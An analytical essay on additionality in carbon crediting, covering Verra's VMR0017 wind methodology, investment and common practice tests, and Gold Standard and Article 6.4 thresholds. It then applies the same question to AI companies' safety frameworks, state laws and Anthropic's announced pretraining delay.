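Verra had the stronger argument. Unused wind potential does not show that a lack of credits is holding back development, and developers were building Indian wind farms without credits more than a decade earlier. But Verra's answer also means that eligibility is now very weak evidence of additionality. Excluding profitable projects depends almost entirely on the investment analysis, and the CDM's version of that analysis failed to exclude them in India.

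Brazilian companies made a similar case. ABEEólica and Auren, an energy trader, pointed to real interest rates above 10%, the end of subsidies, and grids too congested to take all the power wind farms could generate. Credits are poorly suited to removing these obstacles. Low-carbon sources supplied 90% of Brazil's electricity in 2024, according to ABEEólica, and a wind farm on a clean grid earns few credits. With an emission factor of 0.2, the 50 MW wind farm would need about $25 per credit to reach a 10% return.

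The main opponent, the company Jenweedie, said that carbon markets had already supported these technologies for 15 years and that most grid-connected projects now made financial sense without credits. It wanted Verra to admit only projects with features such as community ownership or better access to energy. Verra called the objection "immaterial", noting that most respondents supported the expansion. Castro pressed Verra to add safeguards and was still recommending extra requirements on local benefits when the review ended. Verra described the expansion as a strategic decision by its top management.

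Majority support is a poor reason to dismiss Jenweedie's point, because only six respondents answered the question about countries, and at least two of the five supporters represented companies that could gain from the change. Verra's other answer, that its reviewers would filter out non-additional projects one by one, is stronger. Their ability to do so depends on how strict the investment analysis is, and Verra had left part of it optional.

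### The condition

VT0008 has three requirements for benchmark analysis:

- (a) Without credits, the project's return is below the benchmark.
- (b) Credits improve the project's economic performance decisively.
- (c) Credits raise the return to the benchmark or above it.

The Council's criteria require all three. Under VT0008, a project that meets only (a) still counts as additional and can earn Verra's credits, though it may not qualify for the label.

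Verra had asked about this in its 2024 consultation. EKI Energy Services supported the option because it would keep the program open to small and innovative projects. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental group, thought flexibility could make sense but expected confusion about what the labels meant. IAVVB, another respondent, objected that a project "is either additional or not", whatever label it seeks.

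IAVVB was right about the logic, because if someone builds a project whose return stays below the benchmark even with credits, the credits were not the deciding factor. An owner who would accept a slightly lower return could argue for a lower benchmark instead. Making (b) and (c) optional keeps the gap that the CDM's test had after 2007.

Castro raised the same problem in 2025 and warned that the Council would not approve a methodology that admitted projects below its standard. Verra replied that it was aiming for conditional approval, under which only projects that met all three requirements could carry the label.

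On 30 April 2026, the Board approved VMR0017 on the condition that a benchmark analysis shows that credit revenue improves the project's economic performance "decisively" and raises its return "to or above the required financial benchmark" (ICVCM, *M49_VCS_VMR0017_v1.0_2026*, 2026). Under VT0008, developers who want the label must include credit revenue when they calculate the return, which the CDM's tool had not required after 2007.

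Verra words the condition slightly more loosely than the Council does. Its page for VMR0017 says that projects must meet (b) and (c) "if a benchmark analysis is applied". VT0008 also allows investment comparison analysis, in which a developer shows that another option would be more profitable without credits, and (b) and (c) do not apply to this method. The ICVCM used a similar clause when it announced the approval of a coal mine methodology at the same time, but it made the approval of VMR0017 depend on a benchmark analysis. The Council's version should prevail because the Council owns the label. The difference may rarely matter for new wind farms, because VT0008 describes benchmark analysis as the suitable method for a grid-connected solar plant and, more generally, for projects whose output other companies could supply.

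### Passing at $10 and failing at $2

Under this condition, the 50 MW wind farm's eligibility for the label depends on the expected credit price. At $2 per credit, its return rises only from about 8.6% to 9.1%, below the 10% benchmark, so it cannot have the label, though it can still earn unlabelled credits if it passes Verra's other tests. At $10, its return rises by 2.5 percentage points, and it qualifies if the auditor considers that increase decisive. VT0008 does not specify how large a decisive increase must be.

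The new test also limits how much a developer can gain by understating its electricity price. A wind farm fails (a) if the price is high enough to make it profitable without credits, and fails (c) if the price is so low that it is unprofitable even with them. The table shows the prices between these limits, using the original emission factor of 0.9.

| Expected price per credit | Electricity prices at which the wind farm meets (a) and (c) |
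|---|---|
| $2 | $63.25 to $65.05 per MWh |
| $5 | $60.55 to $65.05 per MWh |
| $10 | $56.05 to $65.05 per MWh |

The width of each range is the income that credits add per megawatt-hour. At $10 per credit, that is 0.9 × $10 = $9. When credits are cheap, only projects very close to the benchmark can pass, and a small error in the electricity price is enough to produce the wrong result.

Developers using VT0008 must show in a sensitivity analysis that the requirements hold under reasonable variations. A 10% variation around $60 runs from $54 to $66, which is wider than the whole range that qualifies at $10 per credit. The wind farm would fail (c) at $54 and (a) at $66. Even with the most favourable starting price, credits would have to sell for about $13 for the plant to meet both requirements across a 10% variation. A long contract at a fixed electricity price would justify testing a narrower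 variation. Without one, an auditor who applied the tool strictly would reject most wind farms at recent credit prices.

Developers therefore have a strong reason to forecast high credit prices. VT0008 requires them to support the forecast with verifiable evidence from the time of the investment decision, such as contracts for comparable projects, actual sales, market reports or published forecasts. Prices from these sources can differ widely. Ordinary renewable credits sold for about $1 in April 2025, while MSCI's average for well-rated credits of all types was $6.80 that year. At $6.80, the wind farm would pass with an emission factor of 0.9 but fail with 0.7.

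A developer could reasonably argue that labelled renewable credits will sell for more than unlabelled ones. The argument is partly circular, because the project needs the higher price to qualify for the label that would raise the price, but it can still be true. If a buyer signs a contract before construction to pay $10 for each labelled credit, that money may well be why the wind farm goes ahead. A consultant's forecast of $10 is much weaker evidence, especially if the developer's bank ignored it when deciding whether to lend.

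The condition does not exclude every profitable project either. A developer that privately expects $66 for its electricity but reports $60, and has good evidence for a $10 credit price, meets all three requirements. The rules on lenders' figures and on the highest available price are the main protection against this underreporting.

### Old plants and late applicants

Owners of registered plants can switch to VMR0017 during their crediting period, and Verra lets them recalculate past reductions with the new tools. However, none of the credits that programs had already issued qualify for the label. An old plant's future credits might qualify if its owner can show, with records from the time, that credits were decisive, but few owners are likely to have such records.

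Developers can still register plants under the old ACM0002 rules until 31 December 2026 if they meet the earlier limits on countries, according to Verra's *ACM0002 Grid-connected electricity generation from renewable sources* (2024). They can then keep using those rules for the rest of the crediting period, but the credits cannot carry the label.

Verra's deadline for plants in the newly admitted countries is generous. Developers have up to four years from the start of the crediting period to apply, but no later than 23 April 2028. Most other projects have two years, and the Council gives two or three years as examples of a reasonable limit in its criteria. An Indian wind farm that began generating in May 2024 could still apply in early 2028. Its developer decided to build when Verra did not accept Indian wind farms, so it can hardly have been counting on Verra's credits unless it expected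 the rules to change.

To get the label, such a developer would have to produce evidence from the time of its decision that it expected enough credit revenue. A careful auditor should usually reject the claim. To get unlabelled credits, the developer need only show that the plant's return fell short without credit revenue and pass the other tests, so late applicants are most likely to succeed this way.

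### Waiting for the first labelled credits

The Council said it expected a large pipeline of projects but gave no number. Verra's page for VMR0017 lists no registered projects, and neither organisation's announcements about the methodology mention any labelled credits from it. Some delay is normal, because a new plant must register, generate electricity and pass a second audit before it receives credits. The coal mine methodology suggests the supply may also be small. Developers had issued about 6.4 million credits under its approved versions, but the Council expected few to qualify because it had limited the approval to certain kinds of mine gas and required Verra's new additionality test.

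The expert group on renewable energy that the Council announced in 2024 had made no visible progress by April 2026. The Council's *Board Observations for RE* (2024) had been more cautious than the announcement, saying that such a program "might be helpful" if resources allowed. In March 2026 its *Continuous Improvement Work Programs* marked several other programs as completed or ongoing but gave no status for this one. *Standardised & Innovative Crediting Approaches*, also from the Council, still described the program's work in the future tense and listed no report from it, but did list an April 2026 report on closing coal plants early.

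## Deciding when a technology has become common practice

A developer using VMR0017 must pass a common practice analysis as well as the investment test. If other companies already build similar wind farms without credits, a claim that nobody could do so is probably wrong. A project that counts as common practice is not additional, even if it passes the investment test.

Technologies become common gradually, and programs have set very different thresholds for when one counts as common practice. A renewable technology qualified automatically under the CDM's positive list only if it made up no more than 2% of a national grid, according to UNFCCC's *Ensuring the consistency in definitions of market penetration metrics and thresholds* (2022). Gold Standard's 2019 exclusions used 5%. The CDM's common practice test has a 20% cut-off, but it doesn't measure a technology's share of the grid.

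### The CDM's formula

The current version of the CDM's test, UNFCCC's *Common practice* (2015), took effect in May 2015. Verra based the common practice step of VT0008 on it, and Verra's *Additionality Assessment* (2024) sets out the procedure.

The developer of a 50 MW wind farm first lists the other wind farms in the country with 50% to 150% of its capacity (25 to 75 MW). They must have started operating before the project's start date or before its documents went out for public comment, whichever came first. The developer then removes those that already have credits or have applied for them. The number left is N<sub>all</sub>. N<sub>diff</sub> is the number of these that differ from the project in an essential way. For example, their owners could have received a subsidy that has since ended, or they could have cost at least 20% less per megawatt.

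F = 1 − N<sub>diff</sub> ÷ N<sub>all</sub>

The project is common practice if F is greater than 20% and N<sub>all</sub> − N<sub>diff</sub> is greater than 3.

Suppose the country has 40 wind farms in this size range and 30 of them have credits, so N<sub>all</sub> is 10. If six of the ten had an old subsidy, F is 1 − 6/10 = 40% and four similar wind farms remain, so the project is common practice and fails. If seven had the subsidy, F is 30%, which is still above the limit, but the project passes because only three similar wind farms remain.

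The developer compares wind farms only with other wind farms, so F does not measure wind power's share of the grid. F could be 40% in a country that gets 1% of its electricity from wind or in one that gets half. Users of the CDM's version have evidently found the count confusing, since UNFCCC lists clarifications from 2023 on the meaning of N<sub>all</sub> and on how to separate power plants by energy source.

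The rule on essential differences also gives developers a lot of discretion over which projects to exclude from the comparison. A developer can reasonably exclude a wind farm built with a subsidy that is no longer offered. But governments often change their support for wind power, so a developer may be able to argue that almost every older wind farm is essentially different.

In April 2026 the ICVCM accepted the test in VMR0017, saying that it suitably defined comparable projects by recent uptake and could distinguish similar projects from different ones. This was generous, because VT0008 sets no time window, so a wind farm from 2005 counts as much as one from 2025. The Council's criteria also require programs to compare a technology's uptake with a realistic maximum for the market, and F does not include one.

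### Leaving out plants with credits

Programs have a good reason to leave credited plants out of the count. If those plants exist only because of credits, they are not evidence that anyone would build plants without credits.

Leaving credited projects out of the count assumes that earlier additionality tests worked. Most Chinese wind farms built in the CDM years had credits, and many would probably have gone ahead without them. Excluding these wind farms removes the best evidence that wind power had become common.

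In the extreme case, a technology never becomes common practice. Suppose a country has 100 similar wind farms and 97 have credits. Only three remain in the count, so a new project passes even if all three are similar to it and F is 100%. Later projects will also pass as long as nearly every wind farm applies for credits. Applying removes a wind farm from the count, even if an auditor later rejects the application.

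VT0008 requires developers to leave out plants in Verra's own program but lets them choose whether to leave out those in other programs. A developer can therefore calculate F both ways and submit the more favourable result.

The Article 6.4 mechanism, the CDM's successor, limits this problem. Under the UNFCCC's *Common practice analysis*, in force since October 2025, developers may leave out of the count only plants registered with the mechanism itself, and only for five years after registration. After that, a credited wind farm counts like any other. The time limit doesn't apply to projects whose only income is credits, which makes sense because nobody would copy them without credits, however common they became.

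The five-year limit could wrongly exclude a technology that still depends on credits after many companies have adopted it. Wind power earns most of its money from selling electricity, so for wind this risk seems smaller than the risk of never counting most of the plants.

### Gold Standard's maturity categories

Gold Standard's *Common Practice Analysis* (2025) replaces the comparison of individual plants with a measure of market penetration:

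F = market held by similar projects ÷ whole market for the same product or service

For wind power, this could be the capacity of all wind farms divided by the capacity of all power plants. Wind farms count as the same technology regardless of their size, subsidies or cost. Developers therefore lose most of the arguments available to them under VT0008.

The limit depends on which of three categories the technology belongs to in that country. Methodology developers choose the category and must support their choice with evidence. They also decide whether to measure the existing stock of plants or only recent additions, usually those of the last three years. The figures in brackets apply to Least Developed Countries and small island states, and to technologies aimed at poor households anywhere.

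| Category | Description | Limit for existing stock | Limit for recent additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovator | New, expensive and commercially unproven in the area | 2.5% (5%) | 5% (10%) |
| Early adopter | Commercially viable but held back by significant barriers | 10% (15%) | 15% (25%) |
| Early majority | Growing quickly as costs fall and barriers shrink | 16% (25%) | 25% (35%) |

The categories come from the theory of how innovations spread, which Everett Rogers pioneered. Gold Standard treats 16% as the point where adoption starts to sustain itself. But Rogers got 16% by dividing a bell curve of adoption dates one standard deviation before the average, so the figure is a convenient convention and does not measure when wind farms stop needing credits.

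More mature technologies have a higher market share limit, even though they are less likely to need credits because their costs and barriers have fallen. A technology with 12% of the market fails as an early adopter technology but passes as an early majority one. Authors who want their methodology to admit more projects therefore have a reason to describe the technology as more mature. UNFCCC's tool more sensibly suggests a lower limit where costs are falling rapidly.

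Gold Standard's reason for setting higher limits on recent additions is also weak. Gold Standard argues that a given share of recent sales is stronger evidence of market acceptance than the same share of existing stock. If so, the limit for recent additions should be lower. A better argument is that a growing technology has a higher share of new plants than of all plants, so a single limit would exclude it much sooner if applied to recent additions than if applied to existing stock.

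Gold Standard also excludes credited plants from the numerator, regardless of which program credited them or when. Suppose a grid has 10,000 MW of power plants, including 3,000 MW of wind, of which 2,700 MW earned credits from the CDM. Gold Standard's formula gives 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%, while an Article 6.4 methodology that compared wind with all power plants would give 30%.

### The Article 6.4 rules

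UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, whose second version took effect on 21 May 2026, sets the general requirements for Article 6.4 methodologies. Each methodology that uses a common practice test must define an indicator, an area and a cautious threshold. The indicator must compare a technology's recent uptake or existing stock with a realistic maximum for its market.

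The UNFCCC's tool offers two ways to decide whether a technology has become common practice. The first, which suits power plants, compares similar projects with all comparable ones. The second, which suits products such as cookstoves, measures penetration of a target market. Both can count either units or capacity. The tool suggests a limit of about 3% for existing stock or 10% for recent additions. A higher limit requires supporting evidence and cannot exceed a fixed maximum.

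The first method also requires at least three comparable projects. A developer that finds only two must widen the area and count again, but under VT0008, a developer that finds too few wind farms passes.

| Rules | What developers count | Where | Over what period | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDM and Verra's VT0008 | Uncredited plants of the same type and similar size | Whole country, unless the developer justifies a smaller area | All plants operating before the project's start or publication | F above 20% and more than three similar plants |
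| Gold Standard | Uncredited units or capacity, as a share of the whole market | Whole country, unless the methodology justifies another area | All to date, or usually the last three years | 2.5% to 16% of stock, or 5% to 25% of additions; higher in the poorest countries and small island states |
| Article 6.4 | Units or capacity, including plants credited more than five years ago | Set by the methodology | All to date, or a recent period set by the methodology | About 3% of stock or 10% of additions; at most 16% or 20% (20% or 25% in the poorest countries and small island states) |

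In July 2026 a UN expert panel drafted new versions of both Article 6.4 documents, *Common practice analysis* and *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*. The drafts would extend the rules to programs that add many projects over time, without changing the limits.

### Several answers for Indian wind power

Indian wind power shows how much depends on these choices. The table uses Viviid Green's figures of 46 gigawatts (GW) installed, 302 GW of potential capacity and just under 2 GW added each year. The other figures are round assumptions: 450 GW of power plants of all kinds, 25 GW of new plants a year, 90 GW of solar, 10 GW of wind farms with credits, and a windy state with 12 GW of wind on a 50 GW grid.

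The table uses Gold Standard's limits for an early adopter, except in the last row. It illustrates the choices and is not a formal application of Gold Standard's test, which would always leave out credited wind farms.

| What counts | Share | Limit | Common practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wind farms, as a share of all power plants | 46 ÷ 450 = 10.2% | 10% | Yes |
| New wind farms, as a share of all new plants | 2 ÷ 25 = 8% | 15% | No |
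| Wind farms in the windy state | 12 ÷ 50 = 24% | 10% | Yes |
| Wind farms in the rest of India | 34 ÷ 400 = 8.5% | 10% | No |
| Wind and solar as one technology | 136 ÷ 450 = 30% | 10% | Yes |
| Only wind farms without credits | 36 ÷ 450 = 8% | 10% | No |
| All wind farms, as a share of India's wind potential | 46 ÷ 302 = 15% | 10% | Yes |
| All wind farms, with wind as an "early majority" technology | 46 ÷ 450 = 10.2% | 16% | No |

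The first result is easy to overturn because it is very close to the limit. But the shares range from 8% to 30%, so a different limit would only change which choices affected the result.

Some of these choices are easier to justify than others. Wind and solar plants have different costs and sites, so it makes little sense to combine them. Dividing the country is reasonable if the windy state has different prices and grid connections, but less so if a developer draws the boundary after seeing the figures. VT0008 lets developers propose a smaller area if they can justify it, while under Gold Standard and the Article 6.4 mechanism, the methodology determines the area. The second approach is safer, although developers may write methodologies too.

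The choice of period matters most when a technology is spreading quickly. In an example from UNFCCC's 2022 slides, electric cars made up 1% of new cars in an imaginary country in 2019, 8% in 2020 and 16% in 2021. The three-year average is 8.3%, about half the latest figure. Gold Standard and the Article 6.4 mechanism require the most recent data available but generally accept data up to three years old. If newer figures were missing, a developer applying in early 2022 could still use the 2019 figure of 1%.

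Measuring recent additions usually detects a boom sooner, but in the table, Indian wind power has a lower share of new plants than of existing ones. This could mean that wind power has become harder to finance, as Viviid Green argued, or that developers have found solar power more profitable. An investment analysis is still necessary because both explanations are consistent with the market share data.

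### When a finding expires

Under VT0008, developers do the common practice analysis when they apply, counting plants that were operating by the cut-off date. Wind farms under construction do not count, even if their owners have already committed the money. In a boom, the analysis can therefore lag behind investors' decisions by as long as it takes to build a wind farm.

Gold Standard and the Article 6.4 mechanism also allow a methodology's authors to do the analysis once for a whole class of projects. Gold Standard accepts such a finding for three years, or up to five if official statistics appear less often. After that, the authors must update it or project developers must do their own analysis. Under Article 6.4, authors must also state how long their finding is valid, and the UNFCCC gives three years as an example.

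In a fast-growing market, a finding can become outdated within three years. Electric cars in the imaginary country went from 1% to 16% of sales in two. An outdated finding would do the most damage in Gold Standard's innovator category, where small projects count as additional without an investment analysis. The category works much like the positive lists that the Integrity Council criticised in 2024, except that it has an expiry date.

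The Article 6.4 standard does not require a new common practice analysis when a developer renews a project's crediting period. Developers must check at least at each renewal whether the law now requires the project, but the investment analysis must use the information that managers and lenders had at the project's start date.

Revising a methodology is another chance to change the limit or how developers count. Any change mainly affects later applicants, as with Verra's revision of ACM0002.

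### The investment date or a periodic review

The main reason to judge a project as of its investment date is that later events cannot have caused the decision to invest. Counting later wind farms against the first one in a region would also penalise its developer for showing that wind power could work.

Developers also need to know how long they will earn credits. If the owner of the $60 million wind farm in the earlier example expected to earn $10 credits for five years instead of 20, the project's return would drop from 11.1% to about 9.7%. That is below the 10% benchmark, so the wind farm might never be built. A review that could end the credits at any time would discourage some of the projects that need them most.

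The same calculation also supports limiting how long a project can earn credits, since seven years of credits are enough to raise the return to 10%. A developer could plan around a fixed period announced in advance. If credits instead ended whenever neighbours had built enough wind farms, the loss would be hard to predict or to explain to a bank.

Periodic review is necessary because new developers face different conditions from earlier ones. A finding from 2010 is weak evidence of whether a wind farm proposed in 2026 needs credits. If nobody updates the finding, new developers can qualify for credits because of difficulties that only the first developers faced.

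Review can also show how long an old project's credits remain justified. If, without credits, someone would have built the 2010 wind farm in 2018, when turbines were cheaper, the credits brought it forward by eight years. The owner's decision in 2010 was still additional, but from 2018 the same electricity would have come from a wind farm anyway. At 118,260 credits a year, about 946,000 credits are therefore justified, rather than the 2.4 million the farm would earn over 20 years.

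A crediting program should use conditions at the investment date to decide whether credits caused a particular plant to be built. It should use current data to decide whether new plants qualify, and to check what would exist today if the old plants had not been built. A program that considers only the investment date will keep crediting reductions that would by now have happened anyway.

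## Applying the case to AI safety commitments

AI safety agreements raise the same question as carbon credits, which is whether the action would have happened anyway. Suppose ten companies pledge to test their models for dangerous abilities, and a year later all ten have done so. Their compliance doesn't show whether the pledge changed their behaviour or they signed it because they already planned to run the tests. The analogy with carbon credits fails in places, but political scientists have long studied a similar problem in treaties.

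### High compliance with easy promises

By the mid-1990s, several scholars had found that states generally keep to their treaties even though other states seldom punish violations. They concluded that good management, such as clear wording and technical help, matters more than enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states choose which treaties to make and rarely negotiate ones they expect to break.

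They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed the school orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her district and 15 in a district without cuts, counts the mistakes and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, who is easier to play, and she can't learn much from counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

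For a treaty, the equivalent of difficulty is depth of cooperation, Downs and colleagues' term for how far states must depart from what they would have done without the treaty. This is very close to additionality. Some well-known treaties were shallow by this measure. The SALT II arms agreement let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, roughly as both already planned. States made most of their cuts in emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol.

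Downs and colleagues use a simple model to show why shallow treaties need little enforcement. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A good record on small cuts is therefore weak evidence that countries would keep a promise to make large ones.

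The main reply is that a treaty can attract states that already intend to comply and still hold them to their promise later. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins made this argument in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), answering a similar critique by Jana von Stein. For example, a government might sign when compliance is easy and still comply when it becomes difficult, because breaking its promise would damage its reputation. The reply is sound because selection makes a treaty's effect hard to measure but does not show that the effect is zero, just as similar returns did not prove that no Chinese wind farm needed credits.

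### Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2027

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. No law required either company to do so. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024.

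Four days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company also promised to set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold.

The promise to publish required nothing new of Anthropic and OpenAI, though it may have made their frameworks harder to withdraw. Google DeepMind's case is unclear, because it may have finished its framework in time for the summit. The pledge probably influenced Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published in February 2025, just as it fell due. Several other signatories missed the deadline, which was a failure of compliance but also suggests that the pledge asked for more than those companies would have done anyway.

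California then made the practice a legal duty. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies the duty to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework, and review it every year.

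The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes almost the same duty, with the same thresholds, for models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Few companies will publish a framework only because of it, since California already requires one. But New York requires more detail, and it raises the maximum fine from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

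The table shows when a new promise to publish a framework stopped adding anything, or nearly anything, for different developers.

| Developer | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | It had already published |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | It had already published |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | It had already published |
| Other large developers covered by California's law | 1 January 2026, or earlier if they had already published | The law requires it |
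| Large developers covered only by New York's law, if there are any | 1 January 2027, or earlier if they had already published | The law requires it |
| Developers below the revenue or computing threshold | No date yet, unless they have already published | Neither law requires it |

The legal dates follow the rule of regulatory surplus, which depends on enforcement. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. If breaking a public promise would cost a company more than the penalty in lost customers or staff, the promise may still strengthen the law.

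The law also leaves much of the framework's content to the developer. Each company must describe how it defines and responds to dangerous capabilities, but the law sets no common threshold, so a company that promises little can comply easily. A company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If officials find in 2027 that every company followed its own framework, they will still need to compare how demanding the frameworks are.

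### A delay of six weeks

A company gives up little by publishing a document, but slowing down can let a competitor take the lead. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. They described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. If Downs and colleagues are right, companies are likely to make few promises to slow down without enforcement.

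On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

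One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just a natural gap in the training cycle, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects. This makes the official explanation more credible, although staff with less pretraining to do would also be the easiest to move. The delay was probably additional, but proving this would require the training schedule from before the decision.

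The size of the delay's effect is a separate question. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

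Anthropic has also said it will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The table compares the estimates.

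| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

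Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that developers keep waiting as progress speeds up, when they would lose the most by waiting. Still, the comparison suggests that a short wait repeated for every model could matter much more than a single longer delay.

The six-week delay can therefore be additional and still have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. A large wind farm that needed no credits is the reverse case. To estimate what a commitment achieved, one has to combine the two questions:

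expected effect = probability that the act would not otherwise have happened × size of its effect

If there is an 80% chance that the delay was additional, and it postpones dangerous capabilities by 2.5 days, the expected effect is two days.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so the delay could badly hurt Anthropic's competitive position while barely slowing the industry. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, since a forecast of when capabilities arrive would not count the benefit if Anthropic used the time to make its weights much harder to steal.

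### Dates, tests and better evidence

Carbon markets show why the date of a commitment matters. Anthropic's 2023 framework was voluntary even though California later passed its law, just as early wind farms were additional even though turbines later became cheaper. A company that promises in 2026 to publish a framework deserves much less credit. If California would have passed its law regardless, Anthropic's decision brought publication forward by about 27 months.

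But the early frameworks may have helped bring about the law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices put pressure on others. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices led them to choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take more interest. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the California and New York laws that made publication compulsory give it some support, because their opening findings describe voluntary publication as an "industry best practice". The effect is plausible but hard to measure, as with claims that early wind farms trained engineers and reassured banks.

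A second lesson is to examine the test as well as the company. Suppose a campaign group scores AI developers and gives a point for publishing a safety framework. In 2024 that point distinguished some companies from others. In 2026 California's law requires large developers to publish a framework, so every one that complies gets the point. The companies may be as careful as before, but the point no longer helps identify the careful ones. The Integrity Council had a similar problem in 2024, when it rejected the renewable energy methodologies without finding that all their projects were non-additional.

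The campaign group could instead award the point for something the law does not yet require. California requires developers to describe their approach to outside evaluation, but not to give evaluators wide access. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, which still distinguishes it from a company that only follows the law. Amodei wants legislation to require such access at every frontier company. If such a law passes, the group will need to change its test again.

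Outsiders also need to be able to check the promise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that an earlier, temporary slowdown was a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

Downs and colleagues describe how much it mattered that inspectors could check oil tankers' compliance with pollution rules. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. Outsiders can check an AI company's published framework as easily as inspectors can check a ballast tank, but they can't easily check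 a training schedule the company hasn't disclosed.

The third lesson is that a failed test need not be final. Verra's revised methodology gave wind farms another chance to qualify by requiring records from the time of the investment decision. An AI company that claims to have delayed training could support the claim with similar records, such as the original schedule, bookings of computing power and board papers. Embedded evaluators could compare these with what the company later did, without publishing its secrets.

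California's law may help preserve the evidence and discourage false claims. Developers that black out parts of a required document must keep the full version for five years. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that presented a routine gap in training as a safety delay might break this rule, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

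### No tonnes, few companies and no offsets

Researchers can add up carbon reductions from thousands of projects because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a power plant or a car. AI safety has no common unit like this. Nobody can say how many published frameworks equal one well-guarded set of model weights. Days of delay come closest, but they measure only speed, and the estimates depend on a model of how future AI research will work.

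There are also too few AI companies to use the methods that worked in India. Calel and colleagues could compare hundreds of wind farms, but the Seoul pledge had 16 signatories, and only some of them were building the most capable models. Companies copy one another, too. If a company that never signed publishes a framework because its rivals did, comparing it with the signatories would make the pledge look less effective than it was. Researchers will therefore have to rely more on each company's own records and the timing of its decisions.

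The most important difference is that AI companies do not normally sell their safety measures as offsets. A company can use a non-additional credit to excuse its emissions. An AI company's repeated promise to test its models may add nothing, but it does not entitle another company to skip its own tests. A safety measure does no harm by being routine, though praise for it can mislead the public.

A crediting program should stop issuing credits for an activity once it becomes common without them, but a government may then have good reason to require it. If eight of ten developers already publish frameworks, a legal duty makes the other two publish and stops the eight from withdrawing theirs. California's legislators gave a similar reason. They found that the major developers had adopted the practice but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

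This difference disappears if someone permits another risk in exchange for a safety pledge. Suppose a government lets a company train a more dangerous model because the company has promised a new security measure. If the company had already scheduled and paid for that measure, the government has accepted extra risk and received nothing in return, like the buyer of a non-additional credit. Before making such a bargain, the government should ask for the company's earlier plans and budgets.
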